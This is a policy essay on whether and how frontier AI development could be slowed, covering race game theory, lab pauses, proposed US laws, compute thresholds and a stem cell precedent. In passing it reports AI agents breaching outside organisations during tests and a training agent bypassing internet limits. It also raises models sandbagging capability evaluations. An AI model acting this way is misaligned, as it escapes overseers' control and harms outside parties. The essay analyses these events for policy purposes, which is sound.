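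Carlsmith did not think the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, justified the risk of building it with present knowledge. He thought a company could justify trying only if someone else might build it anyway. So he did not need this excuse to take his own job, but the company he joined needed it to justify its work.

Carlsmith took several objections to joining Anthropic seriously. People who want AI development stopped say that outsiders can push for this better, since the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but thought a pause would be of little use unless someone also learned how to make AI safe. He accepted that Anthropic already employed too large a share of the people who worry about AI, and said he was mostly just accepting the downside of adding to it. He had also negotiated the freedom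 to write about anything except his work there without the company's approval.

Carlsmith's decision to take shares in Anthropic was harder to justify. A reader asked why he was comfortable with it, since someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. Carlsmith admitted the conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for now, partly for what he might donate and partly for the security and freedom they would give him and his family. He planned to keep the decision under review. Anthropic's stock-market debut has since made the conflict more serious for every employee who holds its shares.

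80,000 Hours raises similar worries. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Pay can make it hard to leave, and people tend to absorb their colleagues' views, for good reasons or bad. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

Evidence that insiders change what companies do is thin. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which tied the development of more capable models to safeguards, apparently prompted similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a year. Its newer appeal, *What should you do next?*, urges staff at frontier companies to use their influence while they have it, and cites a group of OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. It also names Jade Leung, now chief technology officer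 of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both had left OpenAI before they did the work that 80,000 Hours praises, so they are better evidence that people can learn useful things inside a company than that they can change it.

### If the careful stop, the careless win

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took up the argument at the level of companies and countries in August 2022. His essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried as a reading, opens by imagining that oil companies and environmentalists belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. AI safety people and AI companies really were that close, and two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander asked whether safety people should instead turn colder towards friends who advanced AI, or press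 for regulation. Grace summarised his reasons for doubt before answering them:

- Pressure would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies.
- An agreement to prevent this would need the whole world, including large and frightening countries that are hard to talk to.
- Campaigning against the companies would betray researchers who were friends of the safety movement, and whose goodwill helped to keep safety on the agenda.

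Grace answered the first by saying that a careful winner helps only if it can make its AI safe. If nobody knows how, who finishes first matters much less. A company that puts its effort into safety may also help its rivals, who can use what it learns.

Grace built a rough model to see how much this second effect could matter. In one example, AI whose aims nobody has made safe has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and is somewhat more likely to use a victory badly. Half of any safety effort by the careful side also benefits the rival. In the model, the careful side does best by going as slowly as possible, although most people would guess that it should race, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace said the model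 was probably not very good, and the case for giving up the race is much weaker if the rival ignores the safety work.

Grace pointed out that people coordinate all the time without treaties. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost everybody can see that it's a bad idea. If building a dangerous AI would be bad for whoever built it, then spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. But this depends on people agreeing about the danger. The researchers in the survey she cited typically put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which is alarming, but someone could still think the gamble worth taking.

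Grace also questioned who "we" are in the sentence "if we slow down, China will win". If the United States would accept limits but fears China, then China is in an excellent position to propose them, and people outside the American government can tell people in China this. She did not accept that asking AI researchers for caution betrays them. Many of them fear AI too, and she thought they had no moral right to endanger everyone else. If some researchers still resented being asked, people outside the safety movement could ask instead.

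Alexander has since argued that the United States could adopt safety rules without losing its lead over China. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he thinks that America has about ten times as much compute, that the rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, and that controls on chip exports matter far more. These figures are good evidence that the country could keep its lead under modest rules, but not that it could do so during a long halt. If American computing power stood still and China's grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips, China would close a tenfold gap in about two years.

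Some people think slowing AI research would be dangerous even if everyone did it. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so when research resumed, developers could use the accumulated compute to make a sudden jump. 80,000 Hours treats this danger as a real possibility, because a jump would leave less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless. The worry is weaker if the slowdown also limits the supply of chips.

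### Carlsmith's example

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer that neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Carlsmith, in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, argued that the race could instead be a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should go after the stag if the other will, and after the hare if not.

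He imagined that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the world that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and the rival shapes that world. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and the outcome is a compromise between the worlds the two would have chosen.

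The answer depends on how much each of those worlds is worth, which Carlsmith did not say. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 100, one led by the rival 60, and the compromise 80, and that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the expected value to your country. The rival's table would be the same with the two countries swapped.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
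|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 72 | 24 |
| You rush | 50 | 37 |

If the rival rushes, you get 37 by rushing and 24 by holding back, which is the familiar case for racing. But if the rival holds back, you get 72 by holding back and 50 by rushing, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. So once both sides are holding back, neither gains by rushing, even if no treaty forbids it.

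Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these values, holding back is better for a side that thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is more than about 37 per cent. Carlsmith warned that pessimism could be self-fulfilling. A government that says its rival is bound to race, and races for that reason, gives the rival good reason to race too.

In one version, holding back is always best. If both countries build superintelligence and each system has its own independent chance of going wrong, humanity survives both only 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Rushing against a rival that rushes is then worth 16, less than the 24 from staying out.

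### What turns it back into a race

The result is fragile, because several common beliefs undo it.

Someone may think that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. Suppose a world led by the rival is worth 0, on a scale where a world led by your own side is worth 100, and the compromise is worth 50. Mutual restraint is then worth 45 and rushing alone is worth 50. Each side now does better by rushing whatever the other does, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma. If the compromise is always halfway between the two worlds, this happens once the rival's world is worth less than about 11. Americans who expect a Chinese victory to mean permanent tyranny may well put it that low.

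Others think the risk is small. It might be 5 per cent if you build first, 10 per cent if your rival does and 2 per cent if neither rushes. With the original values, rushing alone would then be worth 95 and mutual restraint about 78. Both sides would race, although each would still slightly prefer that neither did.

The result also depends on how much safer slowing makes AI. If restraint lowered the risk only to 40 per cent, restraint would be worth 48 and rushing alone would again be worth more. The risk could stay that high if researchers made poor use of the extra time, or if a third country carried on while the other two held back.

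Finally, a government may not believe in the risk at all. Carlsmith observed that such a government would rush no matter what it expected the others to do, and would not want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. A treaty can solve a prisoner's dilemma if each side can check that the other is complying, but a government that sees nothing to gain from the treaty has no reason to sign it.

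Grace had reached a similar conclusion with simpler payoffs. In her game, a side loses one unit by building AI, a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, and everybody loses ten in a disaster. If disaster strikes with probability p, a lone builder can expect 9 − 20p units. Building alone is worthwhile when p is below 45 per cent, and the game is then an ordinary arms race. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each side does best by doing what the other does, and above 90 per cent neither should build. Grace acknowledged that the numbers are invented. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing the race, the first threshold falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, which is within the range that surveyed researchers gave. People who agree on the odds of disaster can therefore still disagree about racing if they differ over how much worse extinction would be than defeat.

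### The pauses of 2026

Carlsmith describes two ways a company can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its advantage to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out and let others pass it. In February 2026 Anthropic in effect limited its promises to burning a lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change weakened the policy that 80,000 Hours had credited with setting an example to the industry, and it made the argument that someone else would do it anyway part of the company's own rules.

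Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI first paused after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A week after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

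At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

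OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The pause was still in force in late September, with no end date set.

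So a leading company can slow down alone, at least for some weeks and in part of its work. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company could sustain a long halt. Each followed an embarrassing failure of the company's own systems, so it had reasons to stop that had little to do with the pace of the field, such as lawsuits, regulators and the safety of its networks. As far as the dates are known, none lasted long enough to test whether a company could fall a year behind and keep its staff and investors.

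Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said he would choose a longer stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. He was speaking only for himself, in an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's post. If nobody could tell whether the model wanted to do harm, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. In the terms of Carlsmith's example, he would want to know how likely the others were to hold back before doing so himself.

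Amodei tried to raise that likelihood on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman had promised to match this commitment, and that Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, had written "Dario is right". Evaluators need not slow a company much, so this promise was easy to match. The evaluators could still be valuable, because a company is more likely to hold back if someone independent can tell it whether its rivals are holding back too.

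In late November Anthropic went further on its own, with its 14-day wait and its postponed pre-training run. Not every rival wants to follow. In September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Some protesters want each company to promise a conditional pause, in which it would stop building more capable models if the other leading developers credibly did the same. If even one leading developer refused, the others would not have to pause.

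## How a law could slow AI research, and where it would fail

Unlike a conditional pause, a law does not need every leading developer's consent. Within its territory, it also binds companies that would have refused to stop. How much it slows research depends on what it requires, whether officials can verify compliance, and how much of the work can continue in forms the law does not cover.

### The law in force

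No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. But the Act exempts research and development that comes before a model goes on the market. A company could train a model in America, use it there to speed up its own research, and sell nothing in Europe.

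American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a law that relies on disclosure and audits. These laws let a state fine a developer but not stop a training run.

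Companies can also treat disclosure as paperwork. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law separate from the safety policy it actually follows. He likes reading companies' risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump had also established a voluntary government review of new models before release, by executive order in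 June. A draft of that order gave the government 90 days with each model, and the signed version gives it 30, according to PPC Land, which reported that Trump had delayed signing after the industry objected.

### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses people and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

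Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, and would require licenses to train and release frontier models. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill was still a plan in late September, and Khanna appears not to have introduced it since.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is milder. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require audits by licensed outside bodies and let the commerce secretary suspend the development or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to BillTrack50. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*.

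None of the three has become law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to take up a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

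The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of the three because it has Republican sponsors. But it would override new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of this kind and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### A compute threshold with a pause

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that a developer can't easily hide it, so lawmakers favor compute as a trigger. The House version of the Ban Act generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the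 pause would cover almost every frontier model built since.

A developer would have to work out the size of each training run before starting it. Inspectors could check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, drawing around 14 megawatts. The electricity supplier, the chip seller and the staff would notice a run of that size.

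The threshold loses force as methods improve, because each year a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Take a model whose training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 46 times the limit. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, an equally capable model will fit under 10^25 after this many years:

years = ln 46 / ln g

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the model fits under 10^25 | Years if the cap halves the rate of progress | Threshold needed after three years to hold capability steady |
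|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The second column also shows roughly how long a fixed threshold delays better models. Until smaller models match the best existing one, nobody can legally build a better one. If the best existing model had taken ten times as much compute as the threshold allows, the wait would be 5.6, 3.4 or 1.5 years.

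The estimates differ because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell a little under 3-fold a year. This measure leaves out most of what developers do after pre-training. Estimates of about 6-fold use scores combined from many tests, which also capture improvements in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The 60-fold figure is the top of the range in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimated how little compute later models needed to match the test scores of earlier ones. Small models can catch up very fast because they often learn from the output of larger ones, and developers may tune them to the tests.

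The fast estimates matter most to a regulator when a large model that others can copy already has the dangerous capability. They are a poorer guide to how soon a small model could do something no model has yet done, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

A cap might also slow efficiency gains. Researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, and some methods show their full advantage only at large scale. Small models also improve by training on the outputs of better, larger ones, and without new large models those gains would eventually run out. In the third column of the table, I assume these effects halve the rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, which doubles the delay. But a cap could instead speed up efficiency gains, since companies barred from building bigger models would put their best people to work on efficiency. I know of no good measurement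 of which effect is larger, because no government has tried a cap.

The Ban Act tries to counter erosion by having the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. The secretary would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 to hold capability steady for three years against a 3-fold annual gain. A hundred of the chips described above could do that much training in three and a half months, so the department would have to watch universities and small firms as well as the big laboratories. If the annual gain were 60-fold, a single chip could reach the lowered limit in about 32 hours, and enforcement would be hopeless.

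Developers could get around the threshold in other ways. A company could train several specialised models below the limit and make them work together, have a smaller model use more compute for each answer, or fine-tune a model that someone else had released. A careful definition would count all the compute used to train a model, including reinforcement learning and the original developer's training. A rule about training is harder to apply to the extra compute a model uses when it answers questions.

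The pause is also open to political manipulation, because it would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who liked AI could rush out weak rules. The pause might harm safety as well as help it. If developers are barred from modifying an existing model, they may be unable to retrain it to remove a dangerous fault, unless the law makes an exception for repairs.

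### Permission to train

Companies would still need prior approval after a pause ended. The Ban Act would require them to send the department a plan before developing an advanced system and to get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled. Khanna would add auditors who work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to a federal agency. His bill would also require companies to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would in effect give insurers a veto.

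The FRONTIER Act lets development go ahead unless the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and orders a halt. If officials are slow or unsure, a company can keep working, whereas a permit system would make it wait. A permit system is therefore much better at slowing research, but also much more likely to hold up harmless work.

The effect of a permit rule also depends on when approval is required. Requiring approval before release keeps a model from customers, but its developer can meanwhile use it to build the next one. Companies fear this rule less than a rule on training because they can do much of their research while they wait, so it slows them mainly through lost revenue. Requiring approval before training would stop the work itself, but officials would have to judge a model before it exists, based on its planned size, its training methods and the behaviour of its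 predecessors.

An embedded auditor could compare the approved plan with records of what the chips did. A company trying to cheat might describe a large run as a series of experiments, or get approval for one purpose and then change the training. It might also deliberately get poor results on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model itself might do so if it could recognise a test. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show would miss much of this. Zvi reports that even companies that welcomed evaluators have not given them an employee's full access, in order to protect trade secrets.

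Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test models above 10^26 operations and fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's value when its shares began trading. A company that thought it was winning the race to superintelligence would willingly pay that. Prison is different because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves. The Ban Act could also end a company, a penalty that Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

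Opponents doubt that the government could judge applications well. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people doing the work, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. A licensing agency would hire specialists, as aircraft and drug regulators do, but it would have to compete for them with laboratories that offer enormous pay. Casar answered that no other industry gets to regulate itself according to its own tolerance for risk. For now, the administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

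### A ban on self-improvement

A ban on recursive self-improvement would target what Coxon and many others fear most and leave other AI research alone, but it would be hard to define what the ban forbids. Khanna defines self-improving AI as AI that people no longer train because it can train itself. He told NBC that nobody can build it yet and that governments should act before anyone can, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

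A ban on that definition would be easy to dodge. A company could let AI design, run and judge every experiment and have one employee approve the results each morning. On paper, a person would still be training the model. But a looser ban would cover AI-assisted research that companies already do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's February 2026 description of how early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped improve the training of later ones. A looser ban might even cover a programmer who accepts a suggestion from a coding tool.

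The Ban Act has a similar problem. It would ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people and modifying their own functions. Today's agents can already write and run code, and a model can mislead people without anyone having built it to. The sponsors' first summary defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which a prosecutor could arguably have applied to models already on sale. The bill as filed instead defines it as AI that surpasses people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

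A time limit is easier to define. Amodei proposes that the law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. An inspector would need to know when the model finished training and what it did afterwards, but wouldn't need to decide whether it counts as "self-improving".

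Such a rule would do little while people and older models still do much of the research, because a company can keep using its previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one did. In a 14-day wait, the company would still do work that would take nearly 12 days with the new model, so it would lose a little over two days. In a 90-day wait, it would lose 15. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. If only the new model could build its successor, the company would lose the whole wait. The rule would therefore delay research least when progress is slow and most when the feedback that people fear has set in.

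Even then the waits might be too short. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of RSI and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days, the length Anthropic has adopted for itself, would total twelve weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which would be useful if somebody used the time well. Häggström thinks the companies need to stop rather than slow down slightly.

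The exemptions are the main way around a waiting period. Anthropic's rule lets a new model do alignment, security and safety work from the first day, and the company decides which work counts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check those decisions. Much research fits both the exempt and the restricted categories. But a ban on AI-run research with no exemptions would slow safety work too, if results like those reported in a post on Noahpinion hold up. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

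Breaches would also be harder to detect than a large training run. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that progress now depends on buying more chips, so each laboratory can tell that its rivals are not far ahead. If AI began producing better methods on the same chips, laboratories could no longer tell this from chip purchases. An inspector would need detailed logs of what each model had worked on, and enough skill to understand them.

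### Limits on chips

Chips are easier to regulate than ideas. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, and they are installed in large data centers with heavy power lines. A government can ban companies from selling the chips, exporting them, or building the data centers.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the last of these. Their bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Local officials or satellite photographs could reveal a building site, but companies could still move chips from serving customers to research, use their existing chips more efficiently, or rent capacity abroad. The bill would also ban chip exports to countries without similar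 protections, which would make renting harder.

A moratorium could slow research a lot. Suppose that compute for experiments would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has been doing, and a moratorium stops all of that growth. In the production function used earlier, if researchers have a weight of 0.3 and compute has a weight of 0.7, the pace of research at the end of the year would be about 57 per cent lower than it would have been. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it would be about 38 per cent lower. Losing half of all researchers would lower the pace by about 19 per cent with the first pair of weights and 34 per cent with the second.

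A real moratorium would do less at first, because companies already have chips on order and half-finished buildings to put them in, and they could give experiments a bigger share of the chips they already own. The figures would also change if compute and researchers can't easily replace each other. But even allowing generously for all this, one year without new chips would probably slow the field more than any wave of resignations so far.

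A ban on building data centres would also hold back much more than frontier AI research, because the same data centres run chatbots, translate documents and help hospitals.

Export controls, by contrast, target other countries. Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Tighter controls could slow Chinese developers and so make an American slowdown easier to accept. By themselves they would not slow American research, and smugglers, foreign cloud services and middlemen in third countries can weaken them.

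### Research abroad and in secret

If one country stops, its researchers and companies could go elsewhere. Johnson warned that rushed regulation would mean losing the race to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

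To move abroad, a frontier laboratory would need a great deal of electricity, staff willing to emigrate and perhaps risk prosecution, and tens of thousands of chips, which the United States could refuse to export. A company could move over several years if a friendly government paid for the power stations, but not in the six months or so that a short pause might last. Relocation is therefore a more serious threat to a permanent ban than to a temporary one.

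The Ban Act would make an international prohibition a goal of American foreign policy, and Khanna wants a treaty with China that includes monitoring of the leading laboratories. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project had earlier imagined an international agreement coming first, but then suggested that starting with regulation at home may be good. An American law would at least give negotiators something to offer, and it would show whether the inspections worked before another country had to trust them.

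Some research might stay where it is and continue in secret. Large training runs are hard to hide, as the electricity figures suggest, but a small team could test new methods on a few hundred chips unnoticed. Employees are the best defence against this. Several at the leading companies endorsed the Ban Act, including a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A company would struggle to hide an illegal project from people like them. This protection weakens as AI takes over the work, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might report it.

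### Who controls the permits

An official who can grant or refuse permission to train frontier AI has a great deal of power over the most valuable companies in the world. A president could use it to reward friendly firms, punish critical ones, or stop everyone except the government's own laboratories from training frontier AI. Even honest regulation may protect the leading firms, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff that new competitors can't.

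Forethought warns, however, that a laboratory in sole control of AI workers more productive than millions of human experts could gain huge power illegitimately. Permits would give officials a say over that power instead of leaving it with a few executives. Courts can review an official's decision, and Congress can require written reasons, fixed terms for the people in charge and equal treatment of government projects. The FRONTIER Act spreads the work among several licensed auditors, which makes abuse by one person harder, though companies might choose the most lenient auditor. The Ban Act gives the task to a cabinet department, whose head the president can dismiss at will.

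### What a slowdown would cost

A law that slowed AI research would also delay whatever good advanced AI would do. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI, and talks of medical breakthroughs. Some of the best-known scientific systems would fall below a threshold of 10^25. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took thousands of times less computing. But if the most important cures need the most general models, as Amodei believes, a threshold would delay those cures. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

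A milder law would have smaller drawbacks. The policy writer Dean Ball signed a letter in July calling for governments to be able to pace AI. He said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. This would only limit future acceleration, so it would do very little for people who think today's pace is already reckless.

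If chips pile up during a pause, the effective compute used to train models could jump sharply when it ends. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, a two-year pause leaves developers with eleven times the compute and methods nine times as efficient, so they could train a model with nearly a hundred times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. Freezing the stock of chips would reduce the jump to nine-fold. Regulators could also end the pause in steps, testing each new model before raising the threshold to allow a bigger one. Officials would have to resist pressure to move faster after two years of waiting.

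### Freedom of speech

Most AI progress comes from ideas, and the American constitution makes it hard for the government to stop people publishing them. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the rules unlawfully restrained speech. It later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

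A ban on papers about more efficient training would therefore be hard to defend in court, and a ban on publishing code might be too. Rules on operating a data centre or training a model are safer because they restrict what people do with machines, though companies could still argue that a model's output, or the file of numbers that makes up the model, counts as speech. A law could thus restrict the use of large amounts of computing more easily than the spread of methods that reduce the amount needed. If a researcher legally published a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a threshold set the year before would be ten times too high.

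## What legal limits did to other kinds of research

No government has capped AI training, so anyone predicting the effects of a cap has to draw on other fields. Governments have restricted research on embryos, viruses, reactors and crops, and economists have measured the effect on stem cell research particularly well. People arguing about AI more often cite nuclear power, modified crops and human cloning, where it is much harder to tell what effect the law had.

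### Stem cells and federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body, which makes them promising for medicine. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, and getting new ones meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing stocks of cells. Creating and studying new lines stayed legal, but scientists had to raise private or state money and set up separate laboratories with their own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how the cells become brain cells, said "I'm limiting my effort in this field", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

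*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) uses RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, to estimate how much stem cell research American scientists would have done without the policy. Both fields began to grow quickly in 1998 after American breakthroughs, scientists thought them about equally important, and laboratories could not easily switch between them. The paper counts later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. If American stem cell research lagged only because science was growing faster abroad, American work on RNA interference should have lagged just as much.

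American follow-on work on stem cells was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The fall in 2001 is puzzling, because Bush announced the policy in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze pending grant applications. But given the same delay, the election could have affected only publications from the later part of 2001, so some of the fall may have had another cause.

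Scientists with other resources worked around the limit. Output fell by about 33 per cent on average at the 25 leading American universities and by 46 per cent at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but was unaffected after that.

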